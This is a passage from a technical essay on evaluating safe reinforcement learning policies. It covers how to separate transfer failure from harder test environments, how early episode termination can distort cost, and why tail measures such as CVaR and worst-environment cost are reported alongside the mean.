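Without the missing column, the study does not measure the effect of longer episodes, although they are one of its two tests. The 85.29% figure already includes any loss from the longer episodes, so it may understate how well the policy did under its actual training conditions. Filling in the column would require no new training, only calculating time in range for the first day of each existing test episode, for both groups of patients.

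### The worst patient, and training on more than one

Kwon and colleagues report results for each diabetes setting but not for each patient, so the worst patient's time in range is unknown. PPO-Lagrangian's average of 75.20% could mean that all nine new patients in each cohort were in range 75.20% of the time. It could also mean that eight were in range 84.6% of the time, almost as much as the training patient, and the ninth never was. The first result would call for a different policy, and the second for finding out what is different about the ninth patient.

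The margins of error in the main table don't distinguish these patterns. On new patients, the standard deviation is 2.63 points for PPO-Lagrangian and only 0.38 for FOCOPS. Kwon and colleagues probably averaged over patients first and then calculated the standard deviation across training seeds, as they did for another set of results. The small figure for FOCOPS suggests that its three training runs gave similar averages, but results for individual patients could still differ widely.

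Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient per cohort to reflect how scarce patient data is in practice. They conclude that the gap indicates "a structural limitation of training-time constraint enforcement". The experiment can't separate that explanation from the simpler one that one patient is not enough. Policies trained on five or fifty patients might have a much smaller gap, just as driving agents in MetaDrive had a lower test cost after training on more maps. The experiment does show that meeting safety requirements on one patient is weak evidence of meeting them on others.

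Training on more patients might also help less than training on more maps did. Two patients can produce the same 14 numbers but need different doses, because the numbers don't include insulin sensitivity. A policy trained on both would have to compromise, perhaps by giving doses that are safe for the more sensitive patient but too small for the other. To check whether more patients help, a tester could reserve patients 6 to 10 for the test, train separate policies on one, two and five of the others, and plot a curve like the one for training layouts. If time in range levelled off below the target, the policy would probably need more information, such as a record of how the patient responded to earlier doses.

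Every policy in the study trained on patient 1 of its cohort, and a different training patient might have produced a larger or smaller gap. Repeating the experiment with training on each of the ten patients in turn would show how much the gap depends on that choice.

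## Telling lost safety from a harder test

A policy can go over budget in a changed environment for at least two reasons. It may have failed to transfer, so its way of avoiding hazards no longer works. Or the new environment may be so difficult that no useful policy could meet the budget there. If a tester adds hazards until every route to the goal crosses one, even a policy trained in that environment from the start will incur cost. The cost generalization gap is positive in both cases, so a tester can't use it to tell them apart.

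### Reference policies and excess cost

To separate the two causes, the tester trains another policy, the reference, in the test environment and compares it with the transferred policy there. Excess cost is the transferred policy's cost minus the reference's, and it accounts for part of the overshoot:

$$\underbrace{J_C(\pi, \xi) - d}_{\text{over budget}} = \underbrace{J_C(\pi, \xi) - J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \xi)}_{\text{excess cost}} + \underbrace{J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \xi) - d}_{\text{harder environment}}$$

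Suppose the budget is 25, the transferred policy has a cost of 40 and the reference has a cost of 35. The transferred policy is 15 over budget and the reference is 10 over, so the harder environment accounts for 10 of the 15 and transfer for only 5. If the reference had a cost of 25, transfer would account for all 15. If the reference is well under budget, at 7 for example, the tester should still measure the excess from 25, because the budget permits any cost up to 25.

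The reference policy has to perform the task as well as be safe. PPO-Lagrangian often meets a tight budget with a policy that makes little or no progress on the task, as it did with the Ant robot in the level 2 Goal task. Compared with such a reference, any overshoot looks like a transfer failure. It is better to set a minimum reward in advance, train references at several budgets, and use the lowest cost among the references that reach that reward.

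The level 3 Lift task in CRAX is an example of a safety budget that no useful policy has met. The task allows a six-legged robot to put only its two middle feet on the floor. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on it. Five met the budget of 25 but earned rewards of 0.1 or less. The other three earned rewards between 15.6 and 17.5, at costs between 107.2 and 135.9. If a transferred policy walked as well as those three at a cost of 110, it would be 85 over budget but only about 3 above the lowest cost among them.

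If any useful policy meets the budget in the test environment, the budget is attainable there, wherever that policy was trained. The safety proof by As and colleagues assumes that a solution exists, but their experiments also provide evidence for it. On four of their six simulated tasks, the policies trained with the extra penalty met the budget and earned close to the optimal reward for the test environment. Domain randomization's violations on those tasks are therefore failures of transfer.

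When the test uses held-out layouts, the reference policy should train on other layouts from the test generator, not on the test layouts. Otherwise it can memorise them and reach a lower cost than any policy could on unfamiliar layouts.

### How far to trust the reference

Training rarely finds the best policy, so a useful policy could have a lower cost than the reference. A badly trained reference therefore makes the environment look harder than it is. If better training lowered the reference's cost in the worked case from 35 to 28, transfer would account for 12 of the 15 instead of 5.

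Ordinary training settings can produce errors of this size. Tomilin and colleagues varied the entropy coefficient, which controls how much a policy is rewarded for varying its actions, on the level 1 Reach task. PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 32.0 and a reward of 11.8 with the coefficient at zero, and a cost of 24.3 and a reward of 117.3 with it at 0.02. A tester who tried only the first setting might have concluded that the budget could not be met.

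A failed training run is weak evidence that a budget is impossible to meet, because the result also depends on the algorithm. On the level 2 Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian received a reward of 16.7 with a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS received 73.3 with a cost of 24.6. The race car in As and colleagues' study never met its budget of 0, although a parked car would presumably have incurred zero cost.

Starting from an already trained policy is sometimes a better way to get a reference than training from scratch. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), CPO learned from less data when it started from a policy transferred from another task. Tomilin and colleagues found that training through levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn gave better level 3 policies on Pathway and Height than training only at level 3. A tester can therefore train one reference from scratch and another from a copy of the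 transferred policy, then keep the better one.

A sweep over seven masses with five training seeds each needs 35 reference policies. On CRAX, one PPO run of 500 million steps on Reach took 13 minutes, so 35 would take under eight hours. At Safety-Gymnasium's top speed of about 20,000 steps per second, the same 35 runs would take about ten days. To save time, the tester can train references only at the values where the transferred policy goes over budget. A reference for a real machine would have to train on the machine itself, a risk that simulation is usually meant to avoid.

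### Passes that mean little

The opposite error is to call a policy safe when almost any policy would have passed. A budget binds if a policy trained without it would exceed it. In CRAX, unconstrained PPO has a cost of 20.2 on level 1 Height and 15.0 on level 1 Pathway, so a budget of 25 does not bind on either.

Whether a budget binds also depends on the algorithm and the environment. Unconstrained SAC exceeded 25 on level 1 Height, so PPO's result there does not mean that the task is harmless. On Pathway, unconstrained PPO's cost rises to 21.8 at level 2 and 36.7 at level 3. A policy trained at level 1 with a budget of 25 may never have had to give up reward for safety, so its failure at level 3 would be little evidence about whether learned caution transfers. To test this on Pathway, a tester should lower the budget to about 10 so that it binds at level 1. Reach needs no such change, because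 unconstrained PPO's cost there is at least 74 at every level.

A useful control is to freeze an unconstrained policy from the training environment and run it through the same test. If it also passes, the constrained policy's pass can't be attributed to its constraint.

A policy that does nothing can stay within even a binding cost budget, and only its reward shows that it has failed the task. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods that learn from recorded data without further trial and error. They scaled reward so that 0 is the lowest total recorded for a task and 1 the highest. On a task in which the Ant robot runs under a speed limit, two methods had a cost of 0.00 and a scaled reward of −1.01. Both count as safe, but their reward was below the lowest recorded total by more than the entire recorded range. Liu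 and colleagues therefore identify the safe methods first, then compare those by reward.

### Episodes that end early

As with the cart-pole in safe-control-gym, a robot that falls early can have a lower episodic cost than one that stays up, because the fall ends the episode. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Episode length | Episodic cost | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mass | 1,000 | 24 | 0.024 |
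| Heavier body, stays up | 1,000 | 50 | 0.050 |
| Heavier body, falls at step 300 | 300 | 15 | 0.050 |

The robot that falls incurs cost at twice the training rate and can no longer stay upright, yet it passes a budget of 25, and its cost generalization gap of −9 looks like an improvement. In a perturbation sweep, cost can therefore go down just as the robot starts to fail.

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compared TRPO-Lagrangian with a variant of SAC on a one-legged robot that hops under a speed limit. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost, but its episodes were shorter, and the researchers warn that early termination makes the cost misleadingly low.

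Training can even encourage a robot to fall. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows that when costs accumulate over time, ending the episode as soon as possible can be a good strategy. In a Lagrangian method, suppose each step earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 0.05. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 20, every further step lowers the training objective, so falling scores better than continuing if it ends the episode. This may have happened with the low-reward policies on level 3 Lift. Every forbidden foot on the floor adds cost at each step, yet their costs were only between 1.1 and 1.6, so the robot probably fell almost at once. Episode lengths would settle the question, but the published results table doesn't include them.

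Two checks catch most of these cases. The first is cost per step, the total cost over all test episodes divided by the total number of steps. The limit here is 0.025, so the robot that falls at step 300 fails. The second is mean episode length, which is needed because a robot that falls at step 5, before it reaches any hazard, has zero cost per episode and per step. In CRAX, the walking and hopping robots can end an episode by falling, but HalfCheetah and the Reach arm never end one early.

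CRAX's version of PPO-Lagrangian uses a per-step limit to adjust $\lambda$. This may explain why PPO-Lagrangian earned little more than half of PPO's reward on level 1 Height, even though the episodic budget did not bind. A humanoid that falls early in training can exceed a cost of 0.025 per step, which would raise $\lambda$, while its episodic cost stays under 25.

The tester can also count falling as a cost. *SafeExplorer* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 to each episode that ends in an unhealthy state and 0 to each that reaches the time limit. Its budget of 0.05 lets the robot fall in at most 5% of episodes. Falls need a separate budget because if the tester added 1 per fall to the hazard cost, the robot in the table would go from 15 to 16 and still pass.

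*OmniSafe* (2023), a library of safe-learning algorithms, includes methods that stop an episode once its cost exceeds the limit. Some of their reported costs are exactly 25.00, a number that comes from the stopping rule and doesn't show what the policy would have done if the episode had continued. On four of the library's speed-limit tasks, methods without a constraint reached average costs between 448 and 960. A tester should switch off such a rule unless the real machine will also stop at the limit.

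### Changes in the scale of cost

Cost can also rise because the test measures it on a different scale. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the same ten seconds of driving costs twice as much if the simulator's time step is halved, because each second then contains twice as many steps. For time step $\Delta t$,

$$\text{episodic cost} = \frac{\text{seconds spent in hazards}}{\Delta t}.$$

The Point robot in CRAX acts every 0.008 seconds and the Ant every 0.05. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a budget of 25 would allow the Point 0.2 seconds in hazards and the Ant 1.25. If the time step has to change between training and test, the tester should convert the budget into seconds first. Even then, the policy acts at a different rate, which is itself a change in dynamics.

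Episode length has a similar effect. CRAX applies its budget of 25 to episodes of 200 steps in Reach and 2,000 in Push. If every unsafe step added 1 to the cost, the budget would allow 12.5% of steps to be unsafe in Reach and 1.25% in Push.

Liu and colleagues found a related problem in two nearly identical tasks in which a robot drives in a circle. Many methods that stayed safe in the Bullet-Safety-Gym suite did not in Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps, and suggest that short episodes make training easier. The budgets also differed between the suites, so the comparison does not isolate either cause.

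More hazards usually mean more cost for the same behaviour, but not in proportion. The Goal task in CRAX has 12, 16 and 20 hazards at levels 1, 2 and 3, and unconstrained PPO has costs of 100.4, 97.3 and 192.7 at those levels. One reason cost doesn't rise at level 2 is that the level has fewer zones to drive through and more solid obstacles. It is therefore more reliable to compare episodes with equal numbers of hazards, as in Tetteh and Fleming's hazard-count analysis, or to train a reference, than to divide cost by the number of hazards.

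### Normalised cost and several budgets

Costs measured against different budgets are easier to compare after dividing each by its budget. Liu and colleagues define normalised cost as

$$C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C + \epsilon}{d + \epsilon},$$

where $C$ is the measured episodic cost and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the budget is 0. A policy passes if the result is at most 1. The choice of $\epsilon$ never changes the verdict, but at a budget of 0 it determines the size of the number. A cost of 1 becomes 11 if $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and 2 if $\epsilon$ is 1.

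Normalising adjusts only for the budget. If a test environment has twice as many hazards and the budget stays at 25, the normalised cost rises by the same proportion as the raw cost.

Earlier studies had mostly used a single budget. Liu and colleagues tested each method at three: 20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. They then averaged the normalised costs, which can hide a failure. Suppose a method has costs of 30, 24 and 40 at budgets of 20, 40 and 80. Its normalised costs are about 1.5, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.87, so it counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest budget by half. A report should list the result for each budget separately. Papers still average across budgets, for instance *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026).

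Checking one policy's cost against several budgets adds no information, since a cost of 31 passes at 35 and fails at 25. Training a separate policy for each budget is more useful. Tomilin and colleagues did this with PPO-Lagrangian at budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted reliably to each budget on every task. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. They scored each policy in its training environment, so the experiment shows how a stricter budget affects reward but not whether the policies would stay within budget in a different environment.

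To find that out, a tester can freeze the three policies and run them in the changed environment. If their costs are 22, 34 and 46, a training budget of about 17 should bring test cost down to 25, though the tester would need to confirm this by running a policy trained at 17 on a fresh test list. If all three costs are about 40, stricter training is not helping. The tester can then train reference policies in the test environment at the same three budgets to see whether any useful policy could do better.

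## Reporting the mean, the tail and the worst environment

A test on 200 layouts with ten episodes each gives 2,000 episodic costs, which a report has to reduce to a few figures. Most studies of safe reinforcement learning report the mean, which can hide very high costs in some episodes or environments.

### Five summary measures

Let $C_{ij}$ be the cost of episode $j$ in test environment $i$. There are $N$ environments with $n$ episodes each, so $M = Nn$ episodes in all.

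| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}$ | Which episodes and environments produce the cost |
| Violation rate | Share of episodes with $C_{ij} > d$ | How far those episodes go over the budget |
| CVaR at 10% | Mean of the $M/10$ highest $C_{ij}$ | Whether the bad episodes come from a few environments |
| Worst-environment cost | $\max_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_j C_{ij}$ | Rare bad episodes in environments that are usually safe |
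| Maximum episodic cost | $\max_{i,j} C_{ij}$ | How often anything like it happens |

The formula for CVaR in the table is an estimate from a finite test. The exact definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{10\%}(C) = \frac{1}{0.1}\int_{0.9}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes do not exceed.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 10% of its episodes and nothing in the rest. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at 10% is 100. A policy that incurs 1,000 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest has the same mean and CVaR, so only the violation rate and maximum distinguish the two. A policy that incurs 26 in 96% of episodes and nothing in the rest has a mean just under 25 and a violation rate of 96%, although no episode exceeds the budget by more than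 1.

Because cost is never negative, the mean also limits the tail. The worst 10% of episodes can't have a higher total cost than all episodes combined, so CVaR at 10% is at most ten times the mean. With a mean of 25, for example, CVaR can be as high as 250. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves the general version of this bound, which also allows for errors in a learned estimate of cost.

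A limit on CVaR is much stricter. If the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of 25 or less, the mildest of them has a cost of at most 25, and so does every episode outside that group. At most 10% of episodes can therefore exceed the budget. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constrains the violation rate directly by requiring a quantile of cost (the level that 90% of episodes do not exceed) to stay within the budget. This also limits violations to 10% of episodes, but it doesn't limit how severe they are.

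Papers use some of these names differently. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses a chance constraint, which counts a single unsafe step as a violation. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode has a violation rate of 0% against a budget of 25, but 100% under this criterion.

The notation for CVaR is also inconsistent. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) first defines CVaR with a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ the share of outcomes outside the tail, but later gives a formula that divides by $\alpha$, which makes $\alpha$ the share inside it. For the policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, "CVaR at 0.1" is 100 if $\alpha$ is the share inside the tail and about 11 if it is the share outside. A report should therefore write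 out "the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes".

Kim and Oh's second formula assumes that costs are Gaussian, so that CVaR depends only on the mean and standard deviation. For the same policy, whose costs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, the formula gives a CVaR of about 63 instead of 100. The assumption makes training easier, but a tester who has the individual episode costs doesn't need it.

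### Averaging over environments

An average over test environments can hide a bad one, just as an average over training layouts can. If a policy has a mean cost of 15 in each of nine test environments and 105 in the tenth, its overall mean is 24, which is within a budget of 25, but its worst-environment cost is 105. A robot that works only in the tenth environment will exceed the budget on average.

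CVaR over all episodes pooled together can hide a failure concentrated in one environment. In a test with ten environments and 100 episodes in each, 10% of all episodes might have a constraint cost of 100 and the rest a cost of zero. The pooled CVaR is the same whether the bad episodes are spread evenly across environments or all come from one.

| | Every environment has one bad episode in ten | One environment is always bad |
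|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean cost | 10 | 10 |
| Violation rate | 10% | 10% |
| Pooled CVaR at 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Maximum episodic cost | 100 | 100 |
| Worst-environment cost | 10 | 100 |
| Environments with a mean over budget | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

All four pooled measures are the same in the two cases, and only the per-environment figures differ. Bad episodes spread evenly across environments suggest a chance event, such as an unlucky goal position or a large push. If one environment is always bad, the owner can keep the robot out of it until the tester finds the cause. Reporting only the worst-environment cost would also be a mistake, because in the first case readers would see a figure of 10 and could not tell that one episode in ten has a cost of 100.

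When there are hundreds of test environments, the worst one may be an outlier, so the tester can also rank the environments by mean cost and average the costs of the worst 10%. For 200 layouts, this is the mean cost of the 20 worst.

These figures require several episodes in each environment. An ordinary Safety-Gymnasium evaluation runs only one episode per layout, so it can't show whether a poor result came from the layout or from chance. Running a deterministic policy again with the same environment seed usually replays the same episode. To get distinct episodes in one layout, the tester has to keep the layout fixed and vary something else, such as the robot's starting position, the later goals or the sensor noise.

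The result also depends on what counts as an environment. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a maze with a short path and a long path to the goal. The long path always costs 4. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the budget is 5. At the start of each episode the simulator places the guard with a fixed probability, and the policy can't observe it. With a probability of 15%, the short path has a mean cost of

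$$0.85 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 20 = 4.7,$$

which meets the budget. If the maze counts as one environment, 4.7 is also the worst-environment cost. If the guarded and unguarded mazes count as two, the worst-environment cost is 20. The second count is better, because the guard's presence is an environment parameter. In all ten training runs, SAC-Lagrangian took the short path.

### Large tails without any change in the environment

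Tetteh and Fleming measured the tails of ordinary constrained policies on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with the Point robot: Goal at levels 1 and 2, and Button at level 1. They tested PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS, though only Goal level 1 has results for all five. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a new layout for each episode and a budget of 25. They calculated each measure separately for every training run, then averaged over runs. The last column below follows from the mean and the CVaR.

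| Algorithm | Task | Training runs | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% | CVaR ÷ budget | Mean cost of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | Goal 1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Goal 1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | Goal 1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Goal 1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 36 |
| CPO | Goal 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 6 |
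| TRPO-Lagrangian | Goal 2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Goal 2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | Button 1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Button 1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 49 |

The tail costs range from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. CPO is the only case where the mean alone would lead a reader to the wrong verdict. Its mean of 19 is within the budget, but the worst 10% of episodes produce almost three quarters of its cost. In the other eight rows the mean is already over budget, so a reader who saw only the mean would reach the right verdict but wouldn't know how high the cost was in the worst episodes.

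The last column distinguishes two kinds of failure with similar means. On Goal level 1, SAC-Lagrangian has a mean of 48 and usually goes over budget even outside the tail. On Goal level 2, its mean is 51, but episodes outside the worst 10% average only 6, so a few very unsafe episodes account for most of the mean. The level 2 policy earns no reward in either its safe or its unsafe episodes.

Each row is based on one to four training runs, and each run's CVaR on only ten episodes, so the exact figures are uncertain. The verdicts are less uncertain, because even the smallest CVaR is more than four times the budget.

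The test layouts came from the same generator as the training layouts, so these tails appeared without any shift. A tester who measures a CVaR of 116 in a changed environment therefore can't attribute it to the change without knowing the CVaR in the training environments. The difference between the two CVaRs, calculated like the cost generalization gap, is the useful figure.

### Attempts to reduce the tail

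Tetteh and Fleming also tried to bring the tail within budget by strengthening the constraint in four ways:

- They trained a predictor of future violations and used it to decide when the policy should put safety ahead of reward.
- They added the unspent part of the budget to the policy's inputs and replaced the reward with a penalty on every step after the budget ran out.
- They raised $\lambda$ according to the costliest of the ten most recent training episodes, or according to the mean and spread of their costs.
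- They estimated the whole distribution of future cost for each state and action, and penalised actions by its upper end.

The archive holds 38 differently configured runs, 29 on Goal level 1 and 9 on Button level 1. Seventeen Goal level 1 policies, including an unconstrained one for comparison, went through the standard test after training. None had a CVaR within the budget. As the penalties grew stronger, reward fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. Ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian did better on both measures, with a CVaR of 110 and a reward of 25.7. On Button level 1, reward was near zero at every setting and CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

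A robot that earns almost no reward could still incur this much cost by stopping or circling inside a hazard, where every remaining step adds to the total. Cost plots for another method in the study fit this explanation, since they show cost building up over long stretches of its worst navigation episodes.

The results were very different on four tasks in which a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. On these tasks, Tetteh and Fleming used OQ-SAC, a version of SAC that penalises high predicted costs and favours actions with uncertain but promising estimates while it collects data. Its CVaR was within the budget in every training run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth run had a CVaR of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a reward of 2,868 and a CVaR of 0, while SAC-Lagrangian had a reward of 3,255 and a CVaR of 597.

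The success did not depend on OQ-SAC's design. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the tail stayed within budget when Tetteh and Fleming removed either the focus on high predicted costs or the optimistic choice of actions. SAC-Lagrangian also kept its tail within the test budget of 25 when they trained it with a budget of 10 on HalfCheetah or 5 on Hopper, although they ran each setting only once. Its reward on HalfCheetah fell to 1,693.

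These results also show that averaging over training runs can hide runs that exceed the budget. PPO-Lagrangian's average CVaR was 15 on Ant and 18 on Hopper, both within the budget, but on each task at least one of its three runs exceeded it. Someone who deploys a single trained policy needs to know how that policy performed, so the report should list each run's result.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that methods can control the tail where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in reward. With OQ-SAC, all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes were within budget, and most of them had high reward. On Button level 1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in reward. But part of this pattern follows from the definition of CVaR. A policy whose CVaR at 10% is within budget must keep at least 90% of its episodes within budget, so safe episodes have to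 be common for a policy to succeed, and their being common doesn't explain the success. Tetteh and Fleming present the pattern as an association. They note that their data can't separate the effect of the kind of task from the effect of how cost arises, since every success was on a running task and every failure was on a navigation task.

To look for differences within navigation, they trained OQ-SAC once for each of five hazard counts on Goal level 1.

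| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The table has only one training run per row, so it can't establish how the number of hazards affects the tail, and the run with two hazards doesn't fit the trend. It does show that the violation rate and CVaR can rank the runs very differently. From 8 hazards to 16, the share of episodes over budget falls from 66% to 37%, while CVaR more than doubles. With two hazards, only 6% of episodes are over budget, the lowest share in the table, but those six episodes must average at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116.2.

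The run with one hazard is probably the study's clearest case of a useful navigation policy that is safe on average but unsafe in the tail. Its mean cost was very likely within the budget of 25, since it would have been only 26.6 even if all 90 safe episodes had used the full budget.

### Tail costs in other recent papers

McCarthy and colleagues report more encouraging results for navigation. They compare SAC-Lagrangian with WCSAC, which constrains CVaR instead of the mean, and with their own method, ORAC, which adds optimistic exploration to WCSAC. They use Goal and Button at level 1 with a longer simulation time step, episodes of 400 steps and a budget of 10. That budget allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe, the same share as 25 in 1,000. They train each method ten times and test each run for 100 episodes.

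McCarthy and colleagues report mean cost next to the average of the worst 50% and the worst 25% of episodes. They trained WCSAC and ORAC at both levels on two tasks, which gives eight results. By mean cost alone, all eight are comfortably within the budget, at between 3.9 and 6.7, but in seven of them the worst 25% of episodes average more than 10.

The exception is ORAC trained on the worst 25% of episodes in the Goal task. Its CVaR at that level is exactly 10.0, and its reward is 32.8, compared with 35.1 for SAC-Lagrangian. The worst 10% of episodes can average at most 2.5 times as much as the worst 25%, so ORAC's CVaR at 10% is at most 2.5 times the budget. The lowest in Tetteh and Fleming's comparison of standard algorithms is 4.4 times the budget. A navigation policy can therefore have a much smaller tail and keep most of its reward, at least on the modified task. However, McCarthy and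 colleagues trained for 5 million steps and Tetteh and Fleming for 1 million, so some of the failures Tetteh and Fleming found may come from short training.

How far the tail cost exceeds the mean depends heavily on the task. In CityLearn, a simulation in which a policy manages a building's energy use through random power cuts, McCarthy and colleagues report the worst 5% of month-long episodes. For all three methods, the average cost of these episodes was only 11% to 12% higher than the average over all episodes. A month contains many hours with and without power, so good and bad periods largely average out within each episode. CVaR over whole episodes can therefore miss trouble during the power cuts. ORAC had slightly higher mean and tail costs than WCSAC, but during power cuts the building was outside the comfortable temperature range in 65% of steps with ORAC, compared with 70% with WCSAC.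 When a particular event causes the danger, the report should include the cost during that event.

Some papers train on the tail but evaluate on the mean. Keswani and colleagues raise $\lambda$ when the CVaR of recent episodes exceeds the limit, but their main Safety-Gymnasium table lists mean cost and marks a method as unsafe only if its mean is above 25. One baseline counts as safe with a mean of 23.86 on the Ant speed-limit task, but that mean is consistent with a CVaR at 10% anywhere from 23.86 to 238.6.

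A policy that meets its limit on average can still violate it frequently, so *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits a distribution to the highest costs. The paper reports zero constraint violations throughout training on several tasks, but the accompanying curves show only that the average cost stayed under the limit. Individual episodes may still have exceeded it.

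### Should the mean or the tail decide?

The main argument for the mean is that a CMDP constrains it. If an engineer sets a limit of 25 on expected cost and the algorithm achieves 24, it has met the requirement. Kim and Oh note that expected cost is also mathematically simpler, because training can estimate it with the same equations as reward. The mean is also more stable than CVaR. In a test of 100 episodes, replacing one zero-cost episode with one that has a cost of 500 raises the mean by 5 and can raise CVaR at 10% by 50.

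The mean is also the right measure when harm adds up. If each unsafe step wears a tyre by the same amount, a fleet's repair bill depends on the total number of unsafe steps, whether they come from a few bad trips or many average ones.

Tetteh and Fleming apply the same budget to the tail, which is a severe test for an algorithm that wasn't designed to control it. If a policy's mean cost equals the budget of 25, as the best policy's tends to in a CMDP, its CVaR can be within 25 only if every episode has a cost of exactly 25. A policy whose episodes all have costs between 20 and 30 would probably fail, although few owners would consider it dangerous.

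This objection applies to the choice of limit, and it isn't grounds for dismissing tails of 110 or 455. Where one bad episode can destroy the robot or injure someone, nine safer episodes don't make up for it. A limit on the mean permits a CVaR of up to ten times the budget, which is too loose to rule such episodes out. Gao and colleagues point out that extreme episodes are scarce, so estimates of the tail vary a lot. This is a reason to run more episodes, since the danger exists whether or not the tester measures it precisely.

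Testers should therefore use the mean to judge whether the policy met its cost budget, and a separate limit on the tail to judge whether it is safe enough to use. They should set that limit before the test, based on how much harm a bad episode does. A very low mean can be enough to answer both questions, because CVaR at 10% cannot exceed 25 if the mean is 2.5 or less. SAC-Lagrangian's average result on Walker2d meets this condition, with a mean of 1.6 and a CVaR of 6.8.

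### A model results table

The table below shows invented results for the wheeled robot from the opening example. They describe one training run with a budget of 25, tested on 200 layouts with ten episodes each. Every episode lasted the full 1,000 steps.

| Test condition | Reward | Mean cost | Violation rate | CVaR at 10% | Worst-environment cost | Maximum episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
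| Training layouts, training mass | 20 | 24.0 | 36% | 58 | 44 | 96 |
| New layouts, training mass | 20 | 24.9 | 34% | 79 | 131 | 240 |
| Training layouts, 30% heavier | 16 | 30.0 | 68% | 62 | 50 | 101 |
| New layouts, 30% heavier | 16 | 31.0 | 55% | 98 | 158 | 290 |

Each additional training run should have its own four rows. The caption should define the violation rate and the tail level. A column for a reference policy's cost would show how much of each overshoot comes from a harder environment.

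On new layouts at the training mass, the mean cost stays within the budget and the violation rate is slightly lower than in training. But one layout has a mean cost of 131, three times the highest in training, so the tester should examine it and the other layouts with the highest costs. With the heavier body, the overall mean exceeds the budget, but the mean cost on the worst layout is only 6 higher than before, the same as the rise in the overall mean. Extra mass seems to add a similar amount of cost on every layout. Training with a smaller budget might offset that increase, but it would probably do little for the layout with a mean cost of 131.

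## How many seeds, episodes and environments are enough

The model results table gives a mean cost of 24.9 on new layouts, just under the budget of 25. That figure would change if the tester repeated the whole experiment. A new training seed would produce a different policy, a new draw of test layouts would include more or fewer hard ones, and the goals, pushes or sensor errors would differ between episodes even with the same policy and layout.

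Suppose a tester trains $R$ policies and runs each for $n$ episodes in each of the same $N$ environments. The variance of the overall mean cost is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{RNn},$$

where $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_W$ are the standard deviations between training runs, between environments and between episodes within an environment. (Some environments are hard for one policy and easy for another, which adds a smaller term that shrinks with $RN$.) Running more episodes per environment reduces only the last term.

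Which terms matter depends on the claim. Someone deploying one trained policy can ignore the variation between training runs, because the other policies will never be used. The claim that PPO-Lagrangian keeps to its budget on new layouts requires all three terms, because it also covers policies that nobody has trained yet.

### A thousand episodes in nine environments

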